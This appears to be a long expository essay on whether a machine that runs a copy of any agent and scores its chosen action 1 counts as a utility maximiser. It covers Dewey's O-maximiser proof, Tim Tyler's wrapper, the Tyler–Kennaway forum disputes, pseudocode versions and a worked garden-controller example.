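# Whether an agent that simulates itself and labels its choice with utility counts as a utility maximiser

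## Agents, utility functions and two senses of "utility maximiser"

An agent is any system that receives observations and responds with actions. For any agent A, we can build a second machine, O, that runs a copy of A, assigns a utility of 1 to the action A would take and 0 to every other action, and then performs the action with the highest utility. O therefore always does what A would have done. Is O a utility maximiser, and if so, does that make A one too?

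Utility maximisation is the standard model of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy, and researchers who reason about future AI systems have borrowed it. In the construction, A is the *inner agent* and O is the *wrapper*. The construction works for any agent whose behaviour a computer can reproduce, and some people conclude that every computable agent is a utility maximiser, which is close to what Daniel Dewey set out to prove with a similar device. Others reply that O's utilities play no part in its choice, because the copy of A determines the choice before any utilities are assigned. Both sides agree about what O will do but disagree about what makes something a utility maximiser, and ordinary usage of the phrase is too loose to settle that.

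### What an agent does and how it does it

At each time step, the agent performs an action and then receives an observation. The agent's *interaction history* is the sequence of all its actions and observations up to a given moment, in order. An *agent function*, or policy, is the rule that gives the agent's next action for each interaction history.

A household thermostat with a set point of 20°C has two actions, heating on and heating off, and its observations are temperatures. Its agent function selects heating on if the latest observation is below 20°C and heating off otherwise. A chess player's agent function is the same kind of object, although it would have to cover every game that could arise and nobody could write it out. Agents that act partly at random need a rule that gives a probability for each action, but the wrapper is already puzzling for agents that don't act at random.

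In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian build their theory on the distinction between an agent function, which is an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, and the program that implements it. They first consider what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". One agent function can have many implementations. For example, a thermostat can use a metal strip that bends as it cools or a chip that looks up each temperature in a table.

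A and O have the same agent function but different programs. If "utility maximiser" describes agent functions, it applies to both or to neither. If it describes programs, it could apply to O but not A, or O's internal workings could rule it out for O as well.

### Utilities, domains and gambles

A *utility function* assigns a number to each member of a set, called the function's *domain*. Writers often leave the domain unstated, but it is usually clear from context.

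The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works with three holiday destinations, which make a convenient small domain. Suppose a traveller's utility function gives Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and suppose she must choose between two gambles. The first gives her an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. The second gives her an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

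EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the second has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the second.

The order of the three cities isn't enough to determine which gamble is better. If Bangkok's utility were 0.55 instead of 0.75, the order would stay the same, but the second gamble would be worth 0.44, less than the first. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the comparison. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the cities utilities of 1, 4 and 5 and the gambles expected utilities of 3 and 3.4, so the second is still ahead.

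For an agent that acts over many steps, the natural domain of a utility function is less obvious than it was with the list of cities. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an agent knows only what it did and what it observed, so the most general choice is to treat interaction histories as the outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a wider domain of complete trajectories, which include states of the world the agent never sees. The choice of domain limits what a utility function can reward. A function over room temperatures must give a room at 20°C the same number whether the heater or the sun warmed it, while a function over interaction histories can give the two cases different numbers because the recorded actions differ. The wrapper assigns its utilities to the actions available to it at that moment, which is a different domain from any of these.

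### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the encyclopedia's example, Bangkok's utility of 0.75 comes from a preference. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam fixed at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75, so Bangkok's utility must also be 0.75.

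John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure is guaranteed to work. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles over a finite set of outcomes obey four axioms, those preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. This kind of result is called a *representation theorem*.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
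- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent likes one gamble at least as much as a second exactly when the first gamble's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

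These axioms rule out some patterns of choice. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but that no utility function over sums of money can fit. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Yet an agent that chooses this way could still serve as the inner agent. The wrapper would assign 1 to the certain sum in the first choice and 1 to the 33 tickets in the second, and none of the axioms would prevent this.

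The theorem also assumes a ranking of every pair of gambles, including gambles that nobody will ever offer. An agent function specifies one action for each history and doesn't rank anything. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems from the outside, makes the same distinction. It starts from a system's behaviour, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and later theorems like it assume that the theorist already has the agent's preferences.

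One can try to close the gap by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because an agent that faces a choice must end up doing one thing or another. If a preference is instead a judgement that one option is better, an agent may have made no such judgement, and a machine's behaviour is weak evidence that it did. So the theorem alone cannot establish from a machine's behaviour that it maximises utility, because someone first has to say what the machine's preferences are.

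### Explicit and as-if maximisers

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an observer can describe the agent's preferences as maximising expected utility, not that anything in the agent does the maximising. An *explicit maximiser* stores or computes utilities and uses them to select its actions. An *as-if maximiser* behaves in a way that an observer can describe as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it.

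A conventional chess program is an explicit maximiser. It searches several moves ahead and estimates a score for the position at the end of each line of play. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose the move that is best for it, to give every legal move a score. It plays the move with the highest score.

A thermostat has a threshold and a switch but no scores. An observer can still give it a utility function that peaks at 20°C and say that it acts to keep utility high. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that the thermostat is the simplest artefact for which this sort of talk makes sense. The paper treats it as a borderline case, since "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are descriptions of about the same length. The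 observer's utility function also depends on how the thermostat is wired. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as Levine suggests, it will chill the room, calling for more cooling the colder it gets. It still follows the same switching rule, but it no longer acts to keep that utility high.

The two categories overlap. The chess program always plays the move with the highest score, so it is both an explicit and an as-if maximiser of that score. It need not be an as-if maximiser of its chance of winning. Russell and Subramanian observe that a program that always calculated the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so real programs stop early and use estimates. Suppose someone ran the chess program on every possible position and stored its moves in a table. A machine that only looked up moves in that table would have the same agent function but no scores,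 so it would be an as-if maximiser but not an explicit one.

Some systems are hard to classify. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go. The network plays at a high level without searching through future moves, and they class it as entirely reactive, although the shortest useful description of it is that it wants to win. But the network also gives each move a probability of being played, and a player that always took the most probable move would be choosing the largest of a set of numbers. The definition of an explicit maximiser doesn't quickly settle whether those numbers are utilities, because it depends on what makes a number a utility.

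Most discussions of utility maximisers don't need to distinguish the two senses. An economist who wants to predict purchases needs only the as-if sense, and an engineer who has just written a scoring function knows that she has built an explicit maximiser. Between those two cases, the meaning can easily shift from one sense to the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a paper on AI risk, begins with the as-if sense. As one possible reason for assuming that advanced agents maximise expected utility, it cites the idea that any sufficiently optimised agent "can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer", because agents that can't would suffer sure losses and optimisation would weed them out. In the model that follows, an expected utility maximiser has final goals, which its utility function describes, and it chooses a path by comparing the expected utility of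 each, which is the explicit sense if read literally. The model's predictions about choices don't depend on the literal reading, so the shift does little harm to the argument at that point.

*Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a survey of common sense in AI, also notes that a utility function may describe an agent's preferences without the agent explicitly maximising it when it deliberates. Philosophers of decision theory have long disagreed about a version of this issue, which Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, frames as whether utilities are psychologically real or merely represent preferences.

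The wrapper is awkward to classify because the two kinds of agent are usually told apart by looking inside for the numbers, and the wrapper has them. If the inner agent is the thermostat and the room is at 17°C, the wrapper runs its copy of the thermostat and gets "heating on". It then assigns 1 to "heating on" and 0 to "heating off", compares the two, and turns the heating on. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a definition in which a utility-based agent assigns utilities to possible outcomes and selects the action with the highest expected utility. Its example is a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort. The wrapper seems to do the same, except that it scores actions rather than outcomes. But the taxi chooses its route by comparing the scores, whereas the wrapper already has "heating on" from the copy before it assigns any numbers.

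## How the wrapper is built and what its proof shows

The thermostat's wrapper scores the actions available at one moment, while Daniel Dewey's similar device scores the agent's entire lifetime at once. The two behave identically until the machine makes a mistake, after which they can differ greatly.

### Dewey's O-maximiser

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) looked for ways to design extremely intelligent agents that keep acting as people intend. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which chooses actions to maximise the rewards it expects from its environment. Dewey replaced the rewards with a utility function and called the result an O-maximiser.

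Write h for the interaction history so far, y for an action the agent could take next, and H for a complete history, one that runs to the agent's last time step. An O-maximiser chooses its next action by this rule:

next action = the y with the highest Σ U(H) × P(H | h, y)

The sum runs over every complete history H that begins with h and continues with y. P(H | h, y) is the probability of H given the history so far, h, and the action y, and U(H) is the utility of H. This is the same expected utility sum as for the traveller's gambles, with complete histories in place of cities. The approach is still in use, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by assigning a utility to each possible interaction history.

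Dewey's draft adds a layer by giving utilities to "outcomes", meaning the overall effects of everything the agent and its environment do to each other. U(H) is then an average over the outcomes that H might lead to. Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence, opened a newsgroup thread about the draft, *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), in which a programmer named Curt Welch objected that this layer adds nothing. The average is one number for each complete history, and the agent needs only that number. Welch is right, at least about the proof, for which the simpler formula is enough.

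Dewey's formula maximises only over the present action. The agent's later actions are part of H, so P has to predict them along with the observations. AIXI instead plans its later actions. The LessWrong post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* gives the formula for an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime, which alternates between picking the best action at each future step and averaging over the observations that could follow it.

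### The proof, line by line

Dewey's proof is four lines long. In the notation above, it goes as follows.

1. Let A be an agent whose next action depends only on its interaction history, so that its next action is A(h).
2. Let U(H) be 1 if every action in H is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.
3. An O-maximiser with this utility function maximises its utility by doing what A does at every step.
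4. So any agent can be rewritten as an O-maximiser.

Line 1 covers every agent that doesn't act at random. Line 2 is always allowed, because the definition of an O-maximiser doesn't restrict U.

Line 3 needs a condition that Dewey doesn't state. Suppose the O-maximiser has matched A so far. If it now takes any action other than A's, every complete history that can follow contains a mismatch, so the expected utility is 0. If it takes A's action, the expected utility is the probability under P that all its later actions will match A's too. Dewey's formula needs that probability to be greater than 0. An O-maximiser that was certain it would fail to match A tomorrow would have no reason to copy A today. A planner that picks its later actions in advance, as AIXI does, doesn't need the condition, because it can plan to match A at every step.

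"Rewritten" in line 4 could mean that for every agent A there is an O-maximiser that does what A does, which lines 1 to 3 establish. It could also mean that A has a utility function of its own. That is a further claim, which lines 1 to 3 don't establish because no step in the proof concerns A's internal workings.

Dewey used the proof for a narrow purpose, to explain why he couldn't find a behaviour characteristic of O-maximisers. In an appendix he had argued that very intelligent reward maximisers behave badly in a characteristic way, and he would have liked to find a characteristic behaviour for O-maximisers too. But if "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form", as he put it in a passage that Tyler quotes, then O-maximisers share no behaviour beyond what all agents share.

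Welch replied that the same trick works for reward maximisers. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what A would do and 0 whenever it doesn't, it will learn to copy A. Hibbard argued that if every reward is 0 except the last, and the last equals the utility of the complete history, the resulting reward maximiser behaves exactly as the O-maximiser does. Dewey answered Hibbard, correctly, that in AIXI's framework rewards arrive from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so the agent's designer can't define them. But someone who controlled the environment could hand out the rewards that Welch described, and Tyler thought that with enough artificial memories of past rewards one could train such an agent to produce any finite pattern of responses. The O-maximiser can copy anything because its designer has complete freedom over U, and whoever hands out the rewards has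 much the same freedom.

The proof comes from the draft that was circulating in April 2011. After a conference on artificial general intelligence accepted the paper, Dewey had to cut four pages. Readers who compared the draft with the six-page published version noticed that the proof was gone, so citations of the proof need to refer to the draft. The abstract had changed too. The draft's abstract mentions "several design approaches", while the abstract of the published *Learning What to Value* discusses only reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and "value learners", which learn their utility function from evidence. Dewey doesn't seem to have withdrawn the argument, and the need to save space is enough to explain the cut.

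### Tyler's wrapper

Tyler had already described a simpler device. By February 2010 Kaj Sotala had posted *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* on LessWrong. He argued that an enormously complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but that other models describe human choices better. Tyler commented on the post that almost any practical model of an agent converts easily into one based on utilities.

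His method is to wrap the inputs and outputs of any computable model and, at each time step, score the model's action 1 and all others 0, as in the thermostat example. A combination of actions, such as moving an arm while speaking, counts as one action.

Unlike Dewey's O-maximiser, this machine makes no forecasts. It has no probabilities or complete histories, and it assigns utilities to actions. Tyler said the wrapper showed that a person could be modelled as a utility maximiser, but acknowledged that he had no equally neat demonstration for *expected* utility maximisers. Dewey's proof does cover expected utility maximisers, although the probabilities contribute very little to the argument.

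### Three versions in pseudocode

The *label-after version* is Tyler's recipe. It runs A first and writes down the utilities afterwards.

```
label_after(h):
    a = A(h)
    for each action b:
        u[b] = 0
    u[a] = 1
    return the b with the highest u[b]
```

The *score-each version* scores each possible action by checking whether A would take it. It chooses an action only after scoring them all, and some people think this affects whether it chooses by its utilities.

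```
score_each(h):
    for each action b:
        if A(h) == b:
            u[b] = 1
        else:
            u[b] = 0
    return the b with the highest u[b]
```

The *whole-history version* uses Dewey's utility function. The code below plans its later actions as AIXI does, so it avoids the extra condition on line 3.

```
utility(H):
    for each step n in H:
        if the action at n != A(history before n):
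            return 0
    return 1

value(h):
    if h is complete:
        return utility(h)
    return the highest expected(h, b) over all actions b

expected(h, b):
    return the sum, over each observation x, of
        P(x | h, b) * value(h followed by b and x)

whole_history(h):
    return the b with the highest expected(h, b)
```

### A garden controller

For example, a controller for a garden bed has three actions, *water*, *drain* and *wait*, and after each action a sensor reports that the soil is *dry* or *wet*. The inner agent A runs for three steps. It waits on the first step, when it has no reading. After that it waters if the latest reading is dry and drains if it is wet.

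Suppose the bed is dry after the first step and wet after the second. A waits, waters and then drains. The table gives the numbers that each version assigns to the three actions, in the order water, drain, wait. For the whole-history version, these numbers are expected utilities. In the last row, the valve jams on the second step, so the controller waits when it should have watered, and then rain wets the soil.

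| Situation | A's action | Label-after | Score-each | Whole-history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, no reading yet | wait | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Step 2, soil dry | water | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Step 3, soil wet, no mistakes so far | drain | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Step 3, soil wet, after a slip on step 2 | drain | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

All the versions agree in the first three rows, although the whole-history version takes far more work. Each step has six possible combinations of action and reading, so three steps give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 complete histories. Eight of them get a utility of 1, one for each possible sequence of three readings, and the other 208 get 0.

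### Probabilities that make no difference

On the first step, the whole-history planner needs a probability that the soil will be dry after it waits. Suppose it uses 0.9. Whether the soil turns out dry or wet, the planner can go on to match A and earn 1, so the expected utility of waiting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. With a probability of 0.2, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1, which is also 1. Watering or draining on the first step gives 0 in both cases.

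So the planner will act the same way however good or bad its forecast is. This is unusual for an expected utility maximiser. If a controller wanted healthy plants and had to pay for water, a bad rain forecast would lead it to make bad choices, and an observer who knew what it wanted could learn something about its forecast by watching when it watered. Watching the whole-history planner reveals nothing about its probabilities, because every set of probabilities leads to the same actions.

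In Dewey's own formula, P also has to predict the agent's later actions, so the planner's beliefs about those actions affect the expected utilities. If it gives itself a 90% chance of matching A on each of two later steps, waiting on the first step has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The alternatives still score 0, so the choice doesn't change. With a 1% chance of failing to match A on each step, the probability of a perfect record is about 0.00004 over 1,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, it is so small that a computer's standard number format rounds it to zero, and a planner using that format would start out indifferent between all its actions.

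### What happens after a slip

In the table's last row, the planner can no longer get a 1, because every complete history it can still reach contains the mistake on step 2. Every action, including draining, therefore has an expected utility of 0, and the machine's tie-breaking rule decides what it does. If it takes the first action on its list, it will water a bed that is already wet, and in a life of 1,000 steps instead of three it would keep watering for the remaining 998.

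(This assumes that the history records what the controller did. If it records only the command that the controller sent to the valve, a jammed valve doesn't count as a slip, although a fault in the controller's own action selection still would.)

The label-after and score-each versions recover from a mistake immediately, because they look up what A would do given the history so far, including the mistake, and do that. In these two versions, O and A have the same agent function, since they give the same action for every history. The whole-history planner is sure to match A only in histories where it has made no mistakes. That is enough for Dewey's proof, because he claims only that the O-maximiser behaves as A does from the start. But an agent function covers every history, including those the agent never expects to reach, so the proof does not show that the planner and A have the same agent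 function.

To fix this, let U(H) be the number of steps in H on which the action matches A's. After the slip on step 2, the planner can still match A on two of the three steps by draining, so it drains. U is still a utility function over complete histories, so the machine is still an O-maximiser. If it can rely on carrying out its plans, it now chooses the same action as A after every history.

The repair has a drawback when slips are predictable, because the planner may then depart from A on purpose. Suppose that wet soil tends to jam the valve, and that the planner takes this into account. It might leave a dry bed dry for one step, giving up one match to avoid several slips later, so its forecast would matter after all. The original all-or-nothing function never rewards such a sacrifice, because a single mismatch loses everything. The label-after and score-each versions can't make one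 either, because they don't look ahead.

### Agents that toss coins

Suppose A instead tosses a fair coin when the soil is dry to decide whether to water or wait. A maximiser with a fixed utility function can do this only if the two actions tie. If watering scores higher, the maximiser always waters. Letting the machine choose a gamble between the two doesn't help, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of the two scores and can't exceed the higher one.

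Dewey's function can be loosened to allow ties. Let U(H) be 1 if every action in H is one that A *might* have taken. In dry soil, watering and waiting then both score 1 and draining scores 0, and the planner can break the tie with a fair coin. But if A waters nine times out of ten, the planner has to break the tie in that proportion. The utilities are the same in both cases, so the proportion has to come from another part of the machine.

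In the label-after version, the copy of A tosses a coin and the wrapper puts a 1 beside whichever action comes up, so the machine waters as often as A does. But the utilities change from run to run for the same history and the same actions, so they form a single utility function only if its domain includes the result of the toss.

The score-each version can go wrong if it runs A afresh for each action, because it then tosses a new coin each time. There is a one-in-four chance that the toss for watering comes out "wait" and the toss for waiting comes out "water", so that all three actions score 0. If the machine breaks that tie at random, it drains a dry bed one time in twelve, which A never does. Tossing the coin once and reusing the result fixes this. Most computer programs that seem to act at random follow a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. A wrapper with the same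 program and seed reproduces their choices exactly, without needing ties.

### What the construction assumes

Building the wrapper requires A to be computable. Dewey's proof that a suitable utility function exists doesn't need this, because in mathematics a utility function can be any assignment of numbers. Tyler makes the requirement explicit, commenting that the conversion works if utility functions may be written in a language that can express any computation. A's program must also finish on every history, because if it runs forever on one, it never produces an action there for the wrapper to label.

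Speed is a practical limit. The label-after version takes slightly longer than A, and the score-each version takes about three times as long in the garden example. If A needed almost all of each time step to decide, a wrapper on the same hardware would act too late. The whole-history version is much slower, because with six combinations per step, a life of 20 steps has about 3.7 quadrillion complete histories. Welch complained that no practical AI could work by examining all its moves many steps ahead. In this case, a programmer could replace the entire search with one call to A and get the same action wherever the search has a unique answer.

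The construction also assumes, as AIXI's framework does, that the environment affects the agent only through its observations. If rain leaked into the garden controller's casing and altered its program, its next action would no longer depend only on its interaction history, so there would be no function A(h) for the wrapper to copy.

### In what sense the agent simulates itself

O runs A, a different program that lacks O's steps for assigning and comparing utilities. People sometimes describe the construction as an agent that simulates itself, which is literally wrong but natural, because O and A behave alike. Someone who regards O as A in a new form will regard the copy inside O as the same agent.

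A program that ran a complete copy of itself to find out what it was about to do would never finish. Suppose the program takes T steps to produce its action. The copy runs on the same history, so it also takes T steps. Simulating the copy step by step takes the program at least one step for each step simulated, and using the result takes at least one more. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. The program would start a copy, the copy would start another, and none of them would ever return an action.

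The wrapper avoids this because the chain ends at A. Someone could put a second wrapper around the first. The outer wrapper would run the inner one, which would run A, and A would return an action. Each layer is a different program from the one inside it.

An agent can also have information about itself without running itself in full. It can store its own source code and prove things about it, or learn an approximate model of itself. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes agents of the second kind, which learn models of how they calculate future values. The wrapper needs neither ability. It contains a complete copy of A but no representation of itself, and it would work even if A were as simple as a thermostat.

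## The dispute over whether the wrapper chooses by utilities

Tim Tyler defended the wrapper for several years on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. His most persistent critic there was Richard Kennaway, and neither persuaded the other. They first argued in late 2009, about whether a robot vacuum cleaner and a thermostat have utility functions. In February 2010 Tyler posted his recipe for the wrapper under *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* and concluded that there was nothing wrong with utility-based models. He and Kennaway argued about Dewey's proof in 2011, and about wrapped models of humans in the comments on ChrisHallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012).

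Kennaway called the wrapper's scoring rule the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the gunman in an old joke who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. He argued that a function even the agent can calculate only in hindsight isn't a utility function, because the agent doesn't use it to choose and an observer can't use it to predict. The comparison is a little unfair to Tyler, because the wrapper writes its 1 after the copy of A has produced an action but before O has done anything.

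### Two claims

Tyler began the 2011 exchange by saying that humans do have utility functions, and he had said the same of any computable agent. When Kennaway objected, Tyler explained that one can build a utility-maximising model that does what the agent does in the same environment. That is a weaker statement, and the exchange runs the two together:

- Claim 1: O is a utility maximiser.
- Claim 2: A has a utility function.

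Someone could accept claim 1, about O, and reject claim 2, about A. A player piano can reproduce a pianist's performance by reading holes in a roll of paper, but that doesn't show that the pianist read holes. Rejecting claim 1 doesn't refute claim 2 either. If Kennaway is right about O, Tyler loses one argument for claim 2, but A could still have a utility function, since it might be a chess program that scores its moves.

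Tyler sometimes used "utility function" to mean more than the wrapper can supply. Later in the same exchange he said that he got his own utility function from natural selection, and that he tried not to let memes, the ideas that spread from person to person, influence his goals. He can't have meant the 1s and 0s, because if a meme had led him to do something, a wrapper around him would have scored that action 1 like any other. He meant goals that persist despite outside influences.

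Another commenter thought that most of the trouble comes from people imagining they can see a utility function in one person, or in themselves, as they can in AIXI. AIXI's function is explicitly part of its design, whereas economists can model a crowd of people as having utility functions. Tyler replied that this was a different issue and didn't interest him much, but it is the difference between his two claims.

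### Tyler's argument and Kennaway's reply

Put as a series of steps, Tyler's case in 2011 was roughly this:

1. A utility maximiser is anything that assigns utilities to all its possible actions and then takes the action with the highest utility.
2. O assigns utilities to all its possible actions and then takes the action with the highest utility.
3. So O is a utility maximiser.
4. O does whatever A does in the same environment.
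5. So A has a utility function.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 only if agents that behave alike must also have the same utility function, and Tyler didn't argue for that.

Kennaway attacked the first half. On his account, O chooses its action by simulating A, labels that action with a 1, and then chooses to perform the action it has just chosen. The last two steps, he said, are irrelevant. He compared the labelling to a cog that spins without driving anything, and to a suggestive name on a symbol in the programming language Lisp. (A programmer can name a symbol HUNGER, but the program will run in the same way if she renames it X17.)

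Tyler answered that the steps can't be irrelevant, because without them O wouldn't be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail. Here the two men were using "irrelevant" differently. If a programmer deletes the scoring from the label-after version, what remains is a program that runs A and returns its action. It behaves the same as before, so the scoring made no difference to *which* action came out, which was Kennaway's point. But the shortened program no longer fits the definition in step 1, which was Tyler's. (What the scores cause while they are still in the machine is a separate matter.)

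The 2012 exchange repeated the dispute with a model of a person in place of A. Tyler was answering the complaint that utility-based models of humans take too much computation. His answer was right on that narrow point, because the wrapper adds so little computation. He added that a model with a few extra bits attached is still a model. Kennaway replied that a car with a hamburger stuck to it is still a car, but the hamburger does nothing for it. He did not dispute the wrapped model's accuracy, but he denied that the utilities contributed to it.

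Another commenter asked Tyler whether the wrapper's utility function could be taken out and used elsewhere. Suppose an engineer has an AI design that compares scenarios and calculates expected utilities using whatever utility function she gives it. Tyler's function would be of little use there, because it scores the garden controller's three actions at the present moment but has no number for "the soil is wet on Friday". The commenter suspected that Tyler was replacing the machine's decision-making part as well as its utility function. That seems right for Tyler's wrapper, which needs only a part that picks the largest number. Dewey's function would fit the engineer's design better, since his own design calculates expected utilities over complete histories.

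### Whether O still needs A

Tyler said that once the O-maximiser exists, A could be discarded. Kennaway said that A is part of O and so can't be discarded. If "A" means the original machine, Tyler is right, because O will run just as well without it.

The copy inside O is harder to remove, but a programmer can do it when the agent's life is short. Over its three steps, the garden controller can face one history before the first, six before the second and 36 before the third, or 43 in all. A programmer could run A on each history, record a score for each of the three actions in a table of 129 scores, and then delete A's program. The new O would look up the three scores for its current history and choose the action with the highest, without simulating anything.

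This is an exception to Kennaway's description of O as choosing by simulating A. He could reply, with some justification, that the table is only A's choices in another notation, since anyone can find A's action by looking for the 1 in each row. The same holds for any scoring rule that gives 1 to A's action and 0 to the rest after every history, however it works inside. A program can try each action in turn and use the scores to reconstruct everything A would do. The designer can therefore discard A's code, but the wrapper must still encode A's agent function.

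If the agent's lifetime has no limit, the table would be infinite, so O needs a program that computes A's choices, though this need not be A's own program.

### What Turing-completeness contributes

Tyler also appealed to computability. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so it can simulate any other such system, including one that runs A. Tyler added that, as far as anyone can tell, the whole universe is computable, which would extend the argument to human beings.

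Kennaway said he couldn't see how this bore on the question, and he was right. The simulation theorem shows that someone can build O, which he had never denied. His objection was that O doesn't choose by utilities, and the theorem doesn't involve utilities.

The same reasoning would support the conclusion that every computable agent, including the thermostat, believes in astrology, which few people would accept. Suppose a machine runs a copy of A, writes a favourable horoscope for A's action and an unfavourable one for every other action, and then takes the action with the best horoscope. Turing-completeness guarantees that such a machine exists for every computable agent. The machine may follow horoscopes, since it reads them and acts on the best one, and anyone willing to say so can still hold claim 1. The parallel is more damaging to claim 2, which needs some reason besides simulation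 to attribute a feature of the machine to A.

### The Roomba and the thermostat

The 2009 exchange was about machines without the wrapper. Tyler said that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, behaves as though it values clean rooms and has beliefs about things like whether it has just bumped into a wall. He saw little difficulty in modelling it as an expected utility maximiser, though a rather trivial one.

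Kennaway owned a Roomba and didn't recognise the description. Clean rooms were his purpose in using it and its designers' purpose in making it, but he didn't think they were the machine's own purpose. His model could detect unusually heavy dirt and kept working on a filthy patch until the heavy dirt was gone, so he accepted that it had the purpose of removing heavy dirt. But it couldn't detect whether the whole room was clean, and it stopped when its battery ran down or he switched it off. A newer model might keep track of where it had been and how long ago it last picked up dust, and carry on until the whole floor was clean. He would have agreed that such a machine had the purpose of cleaning the whole floor.

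Kennaway's method for settling such cases was to examine how the machine works or to carry out what he called the Test for the Controlled Variable, which comes from the study of control systems. An experimenter disturbs the quantity she thinks the system is controlling and watches whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. If she opens a window in winter, the room cools and the thermostat turns on the heating, which is evidence that it controls temperature. The method lets Kennaway discuss a machine's purposes without assigning utilities, but it doesn't help to separate A from O, because a wrapped thermostat would turn on the heating too.

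Kennaway asked Tyler to state the Roomba's utility function and to show how the physical machine puts it into effect. Tyler compared this to having to produce a suspension bridge to show that one could be built. Kennaway replied that if no one had ever built a suspension bridge, its inventor would have to show, at least with a rough calculation, that a deck hung from cables would hold. He then offered to make the task easier by switching to a thermostat.

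Tyler's answer was that the utility function produces the machine's outputs from its inputs. For a thermostat with a bending metal strip, he said, the function is simple, because the bend is proportional to the temperature. But that is the strip's agent function. If the strip bends by *k* millimetres per degree, the rule *d* = *kT* gives a single bend *d* for each temperature *T*. A utility function also has to give numbers to the bends that the strip doesn't take. One that would do is

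*u*(*d*) = −(*d* − *kT*)²

which is highest when *d* equals *kT* and falls away on either side.

Tyler could have met the first half of Kennaway's demand in one line, by assigning 1 to whichever setting the thermostat selects and 0 to the other. A less trivial function, for a set point of 20°C, would score a room at temperature *t* as −|*t* − 20|, so that each degree away from 20°C lowers the score by one. Suppose the room is at 17°C, and would reach 18°C after an hour with the heating on or 16°C after an hour with it off. Heating then leads to a score of −2 and not heating to −4, so heating scores higher, and the thermostat does turn the heating on.

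Nobody could meet the second half, because an ordinary thermostat computes no scores and is at most an as-if maximiser. As-if maximisation was enough for Tyler's position if he was offering a way to describe behaviour, but Kennaway was asking where in the apparatus the utilities were. Tyler eventually dropped out, saying that the discussion had become tedious. Kennaway complained that he had asked to see the function three times and had been told each time that it existed.

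Kennaway brought up the 1s and 0s in this exchange some months before Tyler posted them as a recipe. He pointed out that anyone can describe any actor as maximising utility by assigning 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, and he meant this as an example of a description so easy to give that it isn't worth having.

### Whether a tautology can be useful

Tyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology, and it is useful. He was right that a statement can be true by definition or by proof alone and still be worth knowing. But Pythagoras's theorem is useful because someone who knows two sides of a right-angled triangle can use it to work out the third. To write down the wrapper's utilities for a given moment, she must already know what A will do, and that is all she can work out from them.

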